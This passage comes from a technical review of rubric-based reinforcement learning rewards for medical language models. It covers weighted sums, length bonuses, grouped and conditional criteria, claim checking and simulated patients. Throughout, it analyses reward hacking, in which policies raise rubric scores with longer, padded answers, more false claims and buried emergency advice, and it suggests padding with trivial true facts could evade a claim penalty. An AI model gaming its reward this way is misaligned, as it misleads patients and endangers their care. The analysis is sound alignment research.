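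Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether meeting presence criteria was linked to longer answers. They compared answers to the same question at eight stages of training, because hard questions tend to produce both low scores and many errors, which would distort a comparison across questions. When an answer met more presence criteria than usual for that question, it also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20). The share of its claims that were false hardly changed, which suggests that the extra errors came from making more claims. Absence criteria had no such link with length.

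This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. Length and scores on presence criteria both rose during training, so they would be correlated whatever the cause. A proper test would train the same policy again with more weight on absence criteria. A rival explanation for the imbalance is that adding the points together causes the problem.

### Rewarding shorter answers

The most direct remedy for long answers is to reward brevity, but a simple bonus for short answers could teach a policy to leave out vital advice. *Baichuan-M2*, whose policy tended to "cover everything" under rubric rewards, describes a bonus that applies only when quality is already high. The team adds it to the rubric reward:

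$$r_i^{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{4}{\sqrt{L_i}} & \text{if } Q > T \text{ and } r_i \ge Q \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$L_i$ is the answer's length in tokens, $r_i$ is its rubric reward, $Q$ is a quantile of the rubric rewards in its group, and $T$ is a fixed threshold. The group must score high enough overall ($Q > T$), and the answer must score well compared with the others in the group ($r_i \ge Q$).

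A qualifying answer earns a bonus of 0.10 at 1,600 tokens and 0.20 at 400 tokens. The difference is worth two points on the 20-point fever rubric. The list of warning signs is worth three points, so a policy that cut it to save 1,200 tokens would lower its reward.

The paper defines $Q$ inconsistently. The text describes it as the 80th percentile of the group's rewards, but the formula computes the 0.2 quantile, which is the 20th percentile. Suppose five answers score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.55. $Q$ is 0.58 under the formula, so four answers receive the bonus, but 0.82 under the text's definition, so only the best answer does. If the threshold were 0.65, no answer would receive the bonus under the formula, but the best answer still would under the text's definition. The formula therefore encourages brevity only once even the weaker answers are good, and then in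 most of them.

On a random subset of HealthBench, the team found that the bonus shortened answers while scores kept rising. They present this only as a graph. Because the scores come from a rubric, they can't show whether the shorter answers also became more accurate or relevant.

Five months later, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the same company's report on its next model, said that rubric training of this kind had encouraged wordiness, defensive stock phrases and invented details. A length bonus can't do much to prevent invented details, because short answers can contain them too.

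### Finding missing criteria in strong answers

Another approach is to improve the rubric before training starts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a rubric's most important gaps are those that prevent it from separating excellent answers from good ones.

Their argument starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty. At the optimum, the policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is about 55 times as large as for one with 0.5. The trained policy therefore mostly writes answers that the rubric ranks near the top, so ranking errors among those answers do the most damage. Under simplified assumptions, they calculate that a reward which ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can still come close to the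 ideal result.

One method begins with rubrics that GPT-4.1 writes from the question alone. It scores a pool of answers from strong models, takes the two best, and asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. GPT-4.1 turns the difference into a new or sharper criterion, and the process repeats with the revised rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the answers had mentioned the imaging.

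The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 health prompts, using different versions of the rubrics as rewards. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the standard Qwen3-8B model, without using a rubric.

| Training signal | HealthBench score | Preferred to Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a strong model's answers | 0.300 | 25.8% |
| Initial rubrics | 0.300 | 21.7% |
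| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 0.291 | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 0.316 | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 0.351 | 34.4% |

The refined rubrics also delayed the point at which further training made answers worse. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the comparisons, so the higher preference rate partly reflects how well the rubrics captured what it tends to rate highly. The improvement on HealthBench's physician-written criteria is better evidence that the new criteria had medical value.

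However, the method mostly adds things an answer should include. Only 6.6% of its changes to the health rubrics introduced penalties or prohibitions, while 16.7% required the answer to state something explicitly. Comparing two excellent answers also can't reveal a fault that neither contains, such as a habit that a small policy develops only during training.

### Adding criteria while the policy trains

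Some faults become visible only once the policy starts making them. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to write research reports, describes a policy that began to include irrelevant computer code while being trained on a request for a survey paper. It reports that the policy produced less code after criteria penalising it were added during training. This example involved only one question, but it shows the appeal of updating a rubric, since hardly anyone would have listed that fault beforehand.

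Rezaei and colleagues do this by comparing answers. At each training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of the policy writes another eight.
2. A language model compares them in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns useful differences into new criteria with weights, then merges duplicates, leaving about eight.
4. The grader scores the policy's answers on the original and new criteria together.

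The instructions allow only positive weights, so the model can address a fault only by writing a criterion that rewards avoiding it. For example, one new criterion rewards an answer that "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

The extra criteria raised the score on held-out rubrics from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts with human-written rubrics, and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science prompts. On AlpacaEval, a general test that compares pairs of answers, the policy's win rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, but by only 2.4 after a correction for length. Much of the gain may have come from longer answers.

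That study included no health prompts, but in *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on HealthBench to compare it with their own. They trained two policies on 4,000 conversations and tested them on HealthBench Hard and on medical questions with model-written criteria from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The figures are percentages of the available points.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard, 4B | HealthBench Hard, 8B | Other medical test, 4B | Other medical test, 8B |
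|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 23.8 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 56.5 |
| Physicians' fixed criteria | 27.8 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 57.3 |
| Online comparison of answers | 8.0 | 37.7 | 38.7 | 57.9 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 42.3 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

Online comparison made little difference to the larger policy and did badly with the smaller one. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller policy's score of 8.0 may reflect a failed run more than a weakness of the method. Still, these results give no reason to expect the gains on general prompts to carry over to health.

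EvoRubrics trains a second model, alongside the policy, to write the criteria. This model gets a higher reward when its rubric separates the policy's answers more widely by score, covers different qualities and resembles the physicians' rubric. Its reward also rises if revising an answer to fit its rubric improves the answer's score on the physicians' rubric. The physicians' criteria therefore still guide training, even though the policy's reward comes from the generated ones.

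Without that guidance, the smaller policy scored 34.0 on HealthBench Hard but only 41.7 on the other medical test, lower than before reinforcement learning. This result is consistent with Shan and Shao's warning that when criteria and policy change together, the criteria can drift and each can reinforce the other's errors. However, the policy trained on physicians' fixed criteria also declined on the second test.

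*EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method with a similar name, trains the policy to write criteria. Averaged over three runs, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 45.1 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 when a frozen model of the same size wrote the changing criteria. It also scored 2.9 points higher than a version in which GPT-4.1 wrote them. The result evidently depends on how well the model writes the criteria, not only on whether they are updated.

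HealthBench scores can't show whether these methods preserve qualities that a rubric leaves out. A longer answer that meets more of the physicians' criteria will score higher even if it contains more false claims that no criterion covers.

### Looking for faults directly

*Baichuan-M3* uses two methods that more directly target faults the rubric does not list. One looks for high-scoring answers that are still flawed. A language model searches these answers for recurring faults and drafts criteria to penalize them, and human experts check the drafts. A new criterion is added to the rubric only if the policy often violates it, and is removed once violations have nearly disappeared.

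Retiring a criterion has little effect while every answer meets it, because GRPO subtracts the points that all the answers share. But if answers later began to fail it, the reward would not discourage the fault until the search found it again.

The other method checks the truth of an answer's claims, whether or not a criterion mentions them. A small model breaks the answer into separate claims, and a search system labels each one supported, refuted or uncertain after consulting authoritative medical sources. Storing earlier verdicts reduces the number of searches by about 85%. The total reward is:

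$$R_i = r_i - \lambda(r_i)\,f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is almost zero when the rubric reward $r_i$ is below 0.75, half strength at 0.85 and almost full strength above 0.95. The team wants the policy to learn to give useful answers before errors are penalized heavily, because a strict penalty from the start could teach it to say very little.

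The penalty for unsupported claims can outweigh the reward for a more complete answer. An answer whose rubric reward rises from 0.75 to 0.85 still drops in total reward from about 0.75 to 0.70 if 30% of its claims are unsupported. The policy has to reduce its share of unsupported claims to benefit from covering more criteria.

Because the penalty depends on the share of claims that are wrong, a policy might also reduce it by adding many true but trivial claims. Repeating the same claim doesn't help, because the team merges claims with the same meaning. The team also weights each claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer, which is meant to make central claims count more. But a trivial fact stated in its own sentence would match that sentence closely and get a high weight, so padding an answer with different true facts could probably still reduce the penalty.

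Baichuan-M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 34.7 for Baichuan-M2. The team also changed the simulated patients and the way it combined separately trained models, so the difference can't be credited to the new criteria or the claim checks alone.

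## How weights and sums let easy points replace vital ones

In the fever example, answers 1 and 2 tie even though answer 2 lacks the emergency advice. The rubric lists that advice and the grader scores it correctly, so the tie comes from the weights and from adding them up.

### Where weights come from

HealthBench's physicians and *Baichuan-M2*'s clinical experts set the points for each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues instead used a fixed weight for each label, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.7 for important ones. They raised the weight for pitfalls from 0.8 to 0.9 in a later version of their paper.

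Neither approach ensures that a vital criterion outweighs the rest combined. In the fever rubric, the thermometer, feeding tips and warning signs total 10 points, so the emergency advice needs more than 10 to outweigh them. At 11 points, answer 1 would score 0.52 and answer 2 would score 0.48. If the rubric then gained another harmless tip worth 3 points, and answer 2 included it, answer 2 would lead again. A physician who assigns points one criterion at a time can easily miss this.

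Weighting criteria by labels such as "essential" and "important" also lets easy points replace vital ones. The average rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' main medical run has 7.5 criteria, worth about 5.4 points in total. On such a rubric, an answer that misses one essential criterion and meets all the others scores about 0.81 out of 1. Two important criteria together also count for more than one essential criterion.

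Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with parts of the rubric removed and tested them on HealthBench questions. The policy trained on all the criteria scored 0.372. The score was 0.376 without weights, 0.384 without pitfalls, and 0.356 with only the essential criteria. These small differences don't show how much weights matter in a sum, because the experiment used implicit aggregation, which doesn't add up weighted scores. A grader can also judge that "says the baby needs emergency assessment today" is important without seeing a label.

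Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of aggregation and found that implicit aggregation did best overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to developers. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) also found that implicit aggregation did better on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions. It scored 0.412, against 0.396 for explicit aggregation, a gap of only eight questions.

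### The weight a criterion has in practice

A criterion's influence also depends on how well the grader recognizes it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[v_j \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[v_j \mid \text{unmet}]$$

$\Delta_j$ is the grader's average score for answers that truly meet criterion $j$, minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is $w_j \Delta_j$. With yes-or-no verdicts, $\Delta_j$ equals the earlier quantity $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

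Suppose the grader always recognizes the thermometer, feeding and warning-sign advice, but often confuses clear emergency advice with a vague remark that fever can be serious. If the gain for the emergency criterion is 0.5, its 10 points have the effect of 5, while the three easier criteria keep their full total of 10. Vital criteria may often be harder to grade, because they tend to concern a judgment rather than a fact that the answer either mentions or omits.

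Fan and colleagues measured these gains for the language model Mistral-7B on a general dataset with known correct verdicts. The average gain for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so criteria with equal weights had very unequal influence.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse when the researchers tried it with the correct verdicts and the grader's continuous scores. The share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the grader's random errors. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers gave the best rankings of the methods they compared, but they tested it as a training reward on writing, not on medicine.

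### A higher score with worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of how a weighted sum affects a medical policy. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics that language models wrote. These rubrics have around 30 criteria each, and the reward was the clipped weighted sum.

They tested the policy on two sets of physician-written HealthBench criteria not used in training. The example-specific criteria mostly check whether an answer contains the right content for one conversation. The consensus criteria cover broader behavior, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

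After training, the score on the example-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages over three training runs, whose consensus scores ranged from 24.3 to 28.4. The consensus score of the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when the consensus score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. Published work usually reports only the example-specific score, which rose here.

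The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In one long answer, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The policy sometimes omits the vital advice and sometimes gives it too late in the answer, and the consensus criteria penalize both.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the grader used for testing:

| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
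| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (main grader) | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite (same family as the training grader) | 78.0 | 69.8 |

All three show a decline, but it ranges from 8 to 28 points. The researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench's consensus criteria. Its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. It is therefore a reasonable but not especially accurate grader, and the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

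Comparisons without a rubric support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

### Why easy points are attractive

If $p_j$ is the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion $j$, the expected reward before clipping is:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{N}$$

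When the weights are equal, raising any $p_j$ by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the expected reward. One criterion may require a clinical decision that the model often gets wrong, while another may need only a stock sentence about drinking enough water. The policy can learn the stock sentence sooner, and the sum gives no extra reward for getting the decision right.

One RubricHub prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. A response earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for repeating the user's statement that the pains followed a car accident.

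The researchers' alternative is to sort the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer complies with everything in it:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{j \in g} q_{ij}}{\sum_g W_g}, \qquad W_g = \sum_{j \in g} |w_j|$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets positive criterion $j$ or avoids the fault described in negative criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if every $q_{ij}$ in group $g$ is 1. The group's weight, $W_g$, is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights.

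For the fever rubric, one group could cover emergency advice and avoiding aspirin (weight 18), and the other could cover advice on thermometers, feeding and warning signs (weight 10).

| Answer | Safety group (18) | Home-care group (10) | Reward with groups | Reward with a clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met | Not met | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Not met | Met | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Met | Met | 1.00 | 1.00 |
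| 4 | Not met | Not met | 0 | 0 |

The mean is still 0.50, so answer 1 now has an advantage of +0.14 and answer 2 has −0.14. Training favors the answer that sends the baby to hospital.

Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose the policy explains the thermometer and feeding 90% of the time each, but lists warning signs only 20% of the time. With a sum, it gains slightly more from improving on the thermometer than on warning signs, because the thermometer has the higher weight. With groups, if the three probabilities are independent, a small improvement on warning signs raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as the same improvement on the thermometer, because the group usually fails to count when the warning signs are missing.

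These benefits depend on grouping the criteria sensibly. If the emergency advice shared a group with the three home-care criteria, and avoiding aspirin had its own group, answers 1 and 2 would tie again at 0.29.

### ProRubric

The researchers call their full method ProRubric, short for protocol-level rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Every description ends with a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. The grader gives one verdict per group, so software doesn't multiply separate verdicts.

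For the car accident, ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The score still adds up the groups' points, so an answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups scores 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25. Possible causes carry twice the weight of recognizing the emergency because their criteria had more points in total.

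A group can also make a minor detail count as much as a vital one. The car-accident answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't tell the patient not to eat or drink, even if it sends them straight to hospital. That advice matters before possible surgery, but hospital staff can give it when the patient arrives.

### Editing answers before training

To see what each reward encourages, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. The table shows the average change in reward on a 100-point scale. "Grouped, original wording" uses ProRubric's groups but leaves every criterion unchanged.

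| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

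With the weighted sum, simply naming a checklist item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. If these effects are additive, an answer could lose its most important sentence, name one more checklist item and still score more than 6 points higher. The needless test did not lower the score because no criterion penalized it.

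ProRubric heavily penalizes including the needless test, but it deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, probably because many of the original answers had already failed the group containing that advice and had no credit left to lose. These results therefore give better evidence that grouping stops rewarding empty mentions than that it protects vital advice.

### What restored the lost quality

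The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards. All scores are averages over three runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward used in training | Consensus criteria | Example-specific criteria | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
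| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed the consensus score. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the fall, although the main point can still be hard to find in a short answer.

The new weights tripled the points for critical criteria, removed points for formatting and duplicates, and turned rewards for needless tests into penalties. If all criteria had started with equal weights, this would have raised the critical criteria's share of the positive points from about 14% to nearly 40%. The consensus score still didn't recover, so a developer can't rely on larger weights to protect vital advice.

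Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall score, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues used, did as well as ProRubric. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. Since it needs no groups or rewritten criteria, it looks like the simpler choice for medical training, though the developer loses the separate verdicts.

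ProRubric's benefit doesn't seem to come from its strict all-or-nothing rule. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, almost the same as the strict version. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the score to 34.5, a drop within the variation between runs.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the final answers, which may have contributed to the improvement. The consensus score was 38.1 when another model wrote the groups, compared with 39.8 for the matching run, so this overlap probably explains little of the improvement.

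None of these methods brought the consensus score back to the untrained model's 54.1. Imitation training did much better, reaching 66.3 on the consensus criteria and 35.1 on the example-specific ones. It used sample answers released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. Picking the best of six good answers optimizes the rubric score far less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning do, which may be why the same kind of score caused no harm here.

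### Missing criteria or faulty addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues link the similar decline in their experiments to faults that the rubrics did not cover. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the problem is adding up the points, not the criteria themselves.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results fit both explanations, because their rubrics had few criteria that penalized faults and they added the points together. The later study provides stronger evidence about the effect of adding points, because it changed only how it combined the criteria, and the consensus score rose by 9 to 11 points.

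But an experiment in the later study's appendix supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers gave every rubric one extra criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows the consensus scores.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
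| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the plain sum helped about as much as grouping the original criteria did, and it didn't lower the example-specific score. Combining the criterion with ProRubric raised the consensus score by 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains. This suggests that missing criteria and summing the criteria are largely separate problems.

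The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of ProRubric, because it asks for nearly what the consensus criteria check. Their caution is fair, since the policy was partly training for the test. The criterion also made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight, and the training grader applied it poorly. The grader marked 54% of the untrained model's answers as failing, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those verdicts and found 52% unwarranted. Even so, this crude criterion recovered 8 points, so the original criteria were probably incomplete.

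Adding up points can explain at most part of the drop in scores. The version of ProRubric that gives a single verdict on the whole checklist doesn't add up points, but the policy trained with it scored 36.9, still 17 points below the untrained model, and its answers averaged 9,600 characters. Missing criteria and grading errors may account for the rest of the drop.

The reward also rose when answers included correct, relevant material that no criterion required. In medicine, adding such material raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, about three times as much as naming an item. ProRubric did not remove this incentive. In a smaller comparison of 35 medical answers, appending extra material raised ProRubric's reward by 48.8 points and the weighted sum by 41.4. This helps explain why ProRubric's answers are still three times as long as the untrained model's.

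Results from other subjects also show that summing points isn't always harmful. The researchers trained separate policies for science, general dialogue and writing, and judged them on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first. With a weighted sum, the average score on these criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Summing seems to cause harm when a rubric rewards adding things that the reader doesn't need.

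Both sides seem partly right, judging by the medical evidence. Changing the aggregation recovers up to about 40% of the lost consensus score, and also adding the missing criterion raises this to a little over 60%.

This conclusion applies only to model-written rubrics, because both studies took theirs from RubricHub. HealthBench's rubrics are much shorter and contain more penalties, so training on them might cause less damage. Both studies also relied on model graders for their main comparisons. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the untrained model's answer above ProRubric's in 33% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%, so it is unclear whether ProRubric's policy is better or worse than the untrained model.

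The later study also tested only single replies. When a policy can earn points in only one reply, training can favor covering every possibility at once. In a real consultation, the policy could ask a question first and give the relevant advice in its next reply.

### Making some points depend on others

A developer can make some points conditional on others instead of grouping criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a strict version, in which an answer's whole reward is 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the fever rubric marked the emergency advice as essential, answer 2 would get no reward for its home-care tips. But if none of the sampled answers gave the emergency advice, they would all score 0 and GRPO would get no training signal from the group.

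*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues) describes a softer method called GEAR. Before training, a language model reads each rubric and links criteria that depend on one another. Some links mark prerequisites; for example, credit for using evidence well should shrink if the evidence is false. Others determine whether a criterion applies; for example, a penalty for omitting a statement of uncertainty makes sense only if the answer gives clinical advice.

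GEAR adjusts the grader's score for each dependent criterion:

$$\hat{v}_j = p_j \prod_{m} \left( \hat{v}_m + (1 - \hat{v}_m)\,\lambda_{mj} \right)$$

$p_j$ is the grader's estimated probability that the answer meets criterion $j$, and the product covers every criterion $m$ on which $j$ depends. The factor $\lambda_{mj}$ is the share of the credit for $j$ that remains when $m$ is unmet. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when $m$ determines whether $j$ applies. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $\hat{v}_j$ in place of the original verdicts.

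Suppose the emergency advice is a strong prerequisite for the three home-care criteria. Answer 2 meets those three but lacks the emergency advice, so their 10 points shrink to 2, and its reward falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Answer 1's reward stays at 0.50. If the grader is 70% sure that an answer gives the emergency advice, the home-care criteria keep 76% of their points, so one doubtful verdict distorts the reward less than it would with a strict rule.

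In this study, the researchers trained on criteria written by physicians. They used 4,500 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 500 for testing, and ran each method three times.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Strict prerequisites | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |

GEAR still led when GPT-4.1 graded the answers with HealthBench's official method, averaging 61.5 compared with 55.2 for the sum. The Qwen policy scored 55.8 when the links were randomly rearranged, so the improvement depends on meaningful links.

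Rubric writers can get part of this benefit without new software. The researchers rewrote each dependent criterion to include its condition, then used an ordinary sum. Across medical, writing and legal tests, this raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR raised it to 73.3. A physician could write, for example, "after telling the parent to seek emergency care, explains how to take the temperature".

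Strict prerequisites did worse than a sum here, but grouping beat a sum in the ProRubric experiments. Grading errors may explain the difference. With strict prerequisites, one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. In 300 human-labeled cases, the strict method kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved for dependent criteria, compared with 65% for GEAR. ProRubric's grader reads each group as a whole, so it can judge the answer's overall meaning.

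GEAR reports scores on ordinary HealthBench rubrics but no separate consensus score, so its results don't show whether the method prevents the decline seen with RubricHub. The method also can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. Two annotators found that 91.7% of a sample of its links were valid, but they didn't check how many useful links it had missed.

### A different reward curve for heart questions

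Ahmadi and colleagues kept the sum but changed how they converted it into a reward, aiming to spread out the scores within each group of answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on heart-related prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, for which GPT-4o wrote the criteria.

Both of their rewards start from two fractions: $s$, the share of positive points earned, and $\rho$, the share of negative points incurred. The first reward is:

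$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 26}\right), \qquad \hat{s} = \max(0,\ s - 0.5\rho)$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria in the rubric. The second is $\max(0,\ 15s - 4.5\rho)$, plus a bonus of 5 if the answer earns every positive point and incurs no negative ones.

On the 500 heart-related HealthBench questions, the starting model's accuracy was 0.362. The first reward raised it to 0.502 and the second to 0.498, compared with 0.396 for explicit aggregation and 0.412 for implicit aggregation. All the trained models began with the same kind of imitation training, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with the starting model.

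The first reward's bonus for long rubrics cancels out in Ahmadi and colleagues' own training formula, although they credit it with much of the reward's success and say it makes the policy learn more from demanding prompts. All answers to a prompt share a rubric, so the bonus multiplies every reward in the group by the same number. That number cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The factor of 20 cancels too, which leaves only the penalty and the mild curve from the exponent of 1.2.

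The paper's example rubric gives a weight of −2 to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". Under the formula, an answer that avoids unsafe instructions would meet this criterion and lose points for it. If the training data contained criteria worded like this, they would have lowered the reward for safe answers.

The F1 scores add little support. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Every F1 score in the paper equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, as would happen if the correct label for every test example were positive. The improvement may be real, but the evidence given for it is weak.

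Neither reward solves the problem in the fever example. Answers 1 and 2 each earn half the positive points and incur no penalty, so the first reward gives both about 9.7 and the second gives both 7.5. Once the points are added up, changing the curve can't recover which ones an answer earned.

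## Rewarding a whole consultation with simulated patients

The rewards described so far score a single reply, which encourages a policy to cover every possibility at once. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever" without saying that the baby is six weeks old. A doctor would ask the baby's age, because the right advice depends on it.

To learn this, the policy needs answers to its questions. A stored conversation contains answers only to the questions its original doctor asked, so developers have another language model play the patient. This simulated patient has a script of facts that the policy can't see, such as the baby's age, and should reveal them only when the policy asks.

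Hidden facts also make the rubric harder to write. "Says the baby needs emergency assessment today" is a fair criterion once the parent has given the age. Before then, "asks how old the baby is" would be better. A question's value may also become clear only many turns later, when the policy reaches the right diagnosis, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which question led there.

### Scoring the next reply

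*Baichuan-M2* avoids the long wait by scoring short pieces of a consultation. This is the last of its three stages of reinforcement learning, after tasks with known answers and single-reply health questions. The loop works as follows:

1. The policy talks with a simulated patient, whose script comes from a de-identified medical record.
2. After each exchange, software extracts a slice of the dialogue so far.
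3. The rubric generator reads the slice and writes criteria for that point in the conversation.
4. The policy writes the next reply, using the slice as context.
5. A grader scores the reply against the new criteria, and training reinforces high-scoring replies.

For the parent's opening message, the generator might write a criterion about asking the baby's age. After the parent answers, it could write one about emergency care. Clinicians selected and weighted the examples the generator learned from, but they don't check the criteria it writes for each slice.

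The finished model scored 55.8 on HealthBench's context-seeking theme, the highest of the models the team compared. The team doesn't report a score for a model trained without the simulated consultations, so it is unknown how much the consultations contributed.

### Patients who say too much

Each patient script in Baichuan-M2 combines medical facts with a personality and a social background. An extroverted patient asks about treatments, for example, and one who is short of money may resist an expensive option. The team found large models played these roles more faithfully but took too much compute to run during training. Smaller models revealed facts the policy hadn't asked for, contradicted their scripts, and ended conversations too early or failed to end them.

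These faults change what the policy learns. If the parent volunteers the baby's age, the policy does not need to ask for it. If the parent gives the wrong age, sensible advice may earn a low score.

To solve this, the team divided the simulated patient into three parts. The first decides when the conversation should end, such as after a diagnosis. The second writes replies that suit the patient's personality, and the third checks the facts against the script to prevent leaks and contradictions. According to the team, this let a smaller model perform about as well as a large one.

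Giving simulated patients a personality seems to make it harder to keep them accurate. DeepSeek-V3, a general model playing the same patients, leaked more irrelevant personal information and followed the medical record less closely when the team added psychological details to its instructions. The team reports that its own simulator stayed in character while its scores on both measures remained stable, but the team still had to filter out dialogues in which the patient repeated itself, the conversation ran on, or the patient and doctor swapped roles.

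### A quieter patient and penalties for single turns

Simulated patients who took the initiative still disrupted consultations and made them hard to reproduce, so *Baichuan-M3* switched to a passive patient who mostly waits for questions. In 75% of training consultations, the conversation starts from scratch and the policy has to draw out the patient's history.

The other 25% begin with prewritten dialogue that contains an interruption, often an anxious question about how serious the illness is. The policy has to answer it and then return to taking the history. The simulated patient doesn't see this dialogue, because it might copy the anxious style and stop being passive. This setup keeps some of the difficulty of a talkative patient, but it exposes the policy only to planned interruptions.

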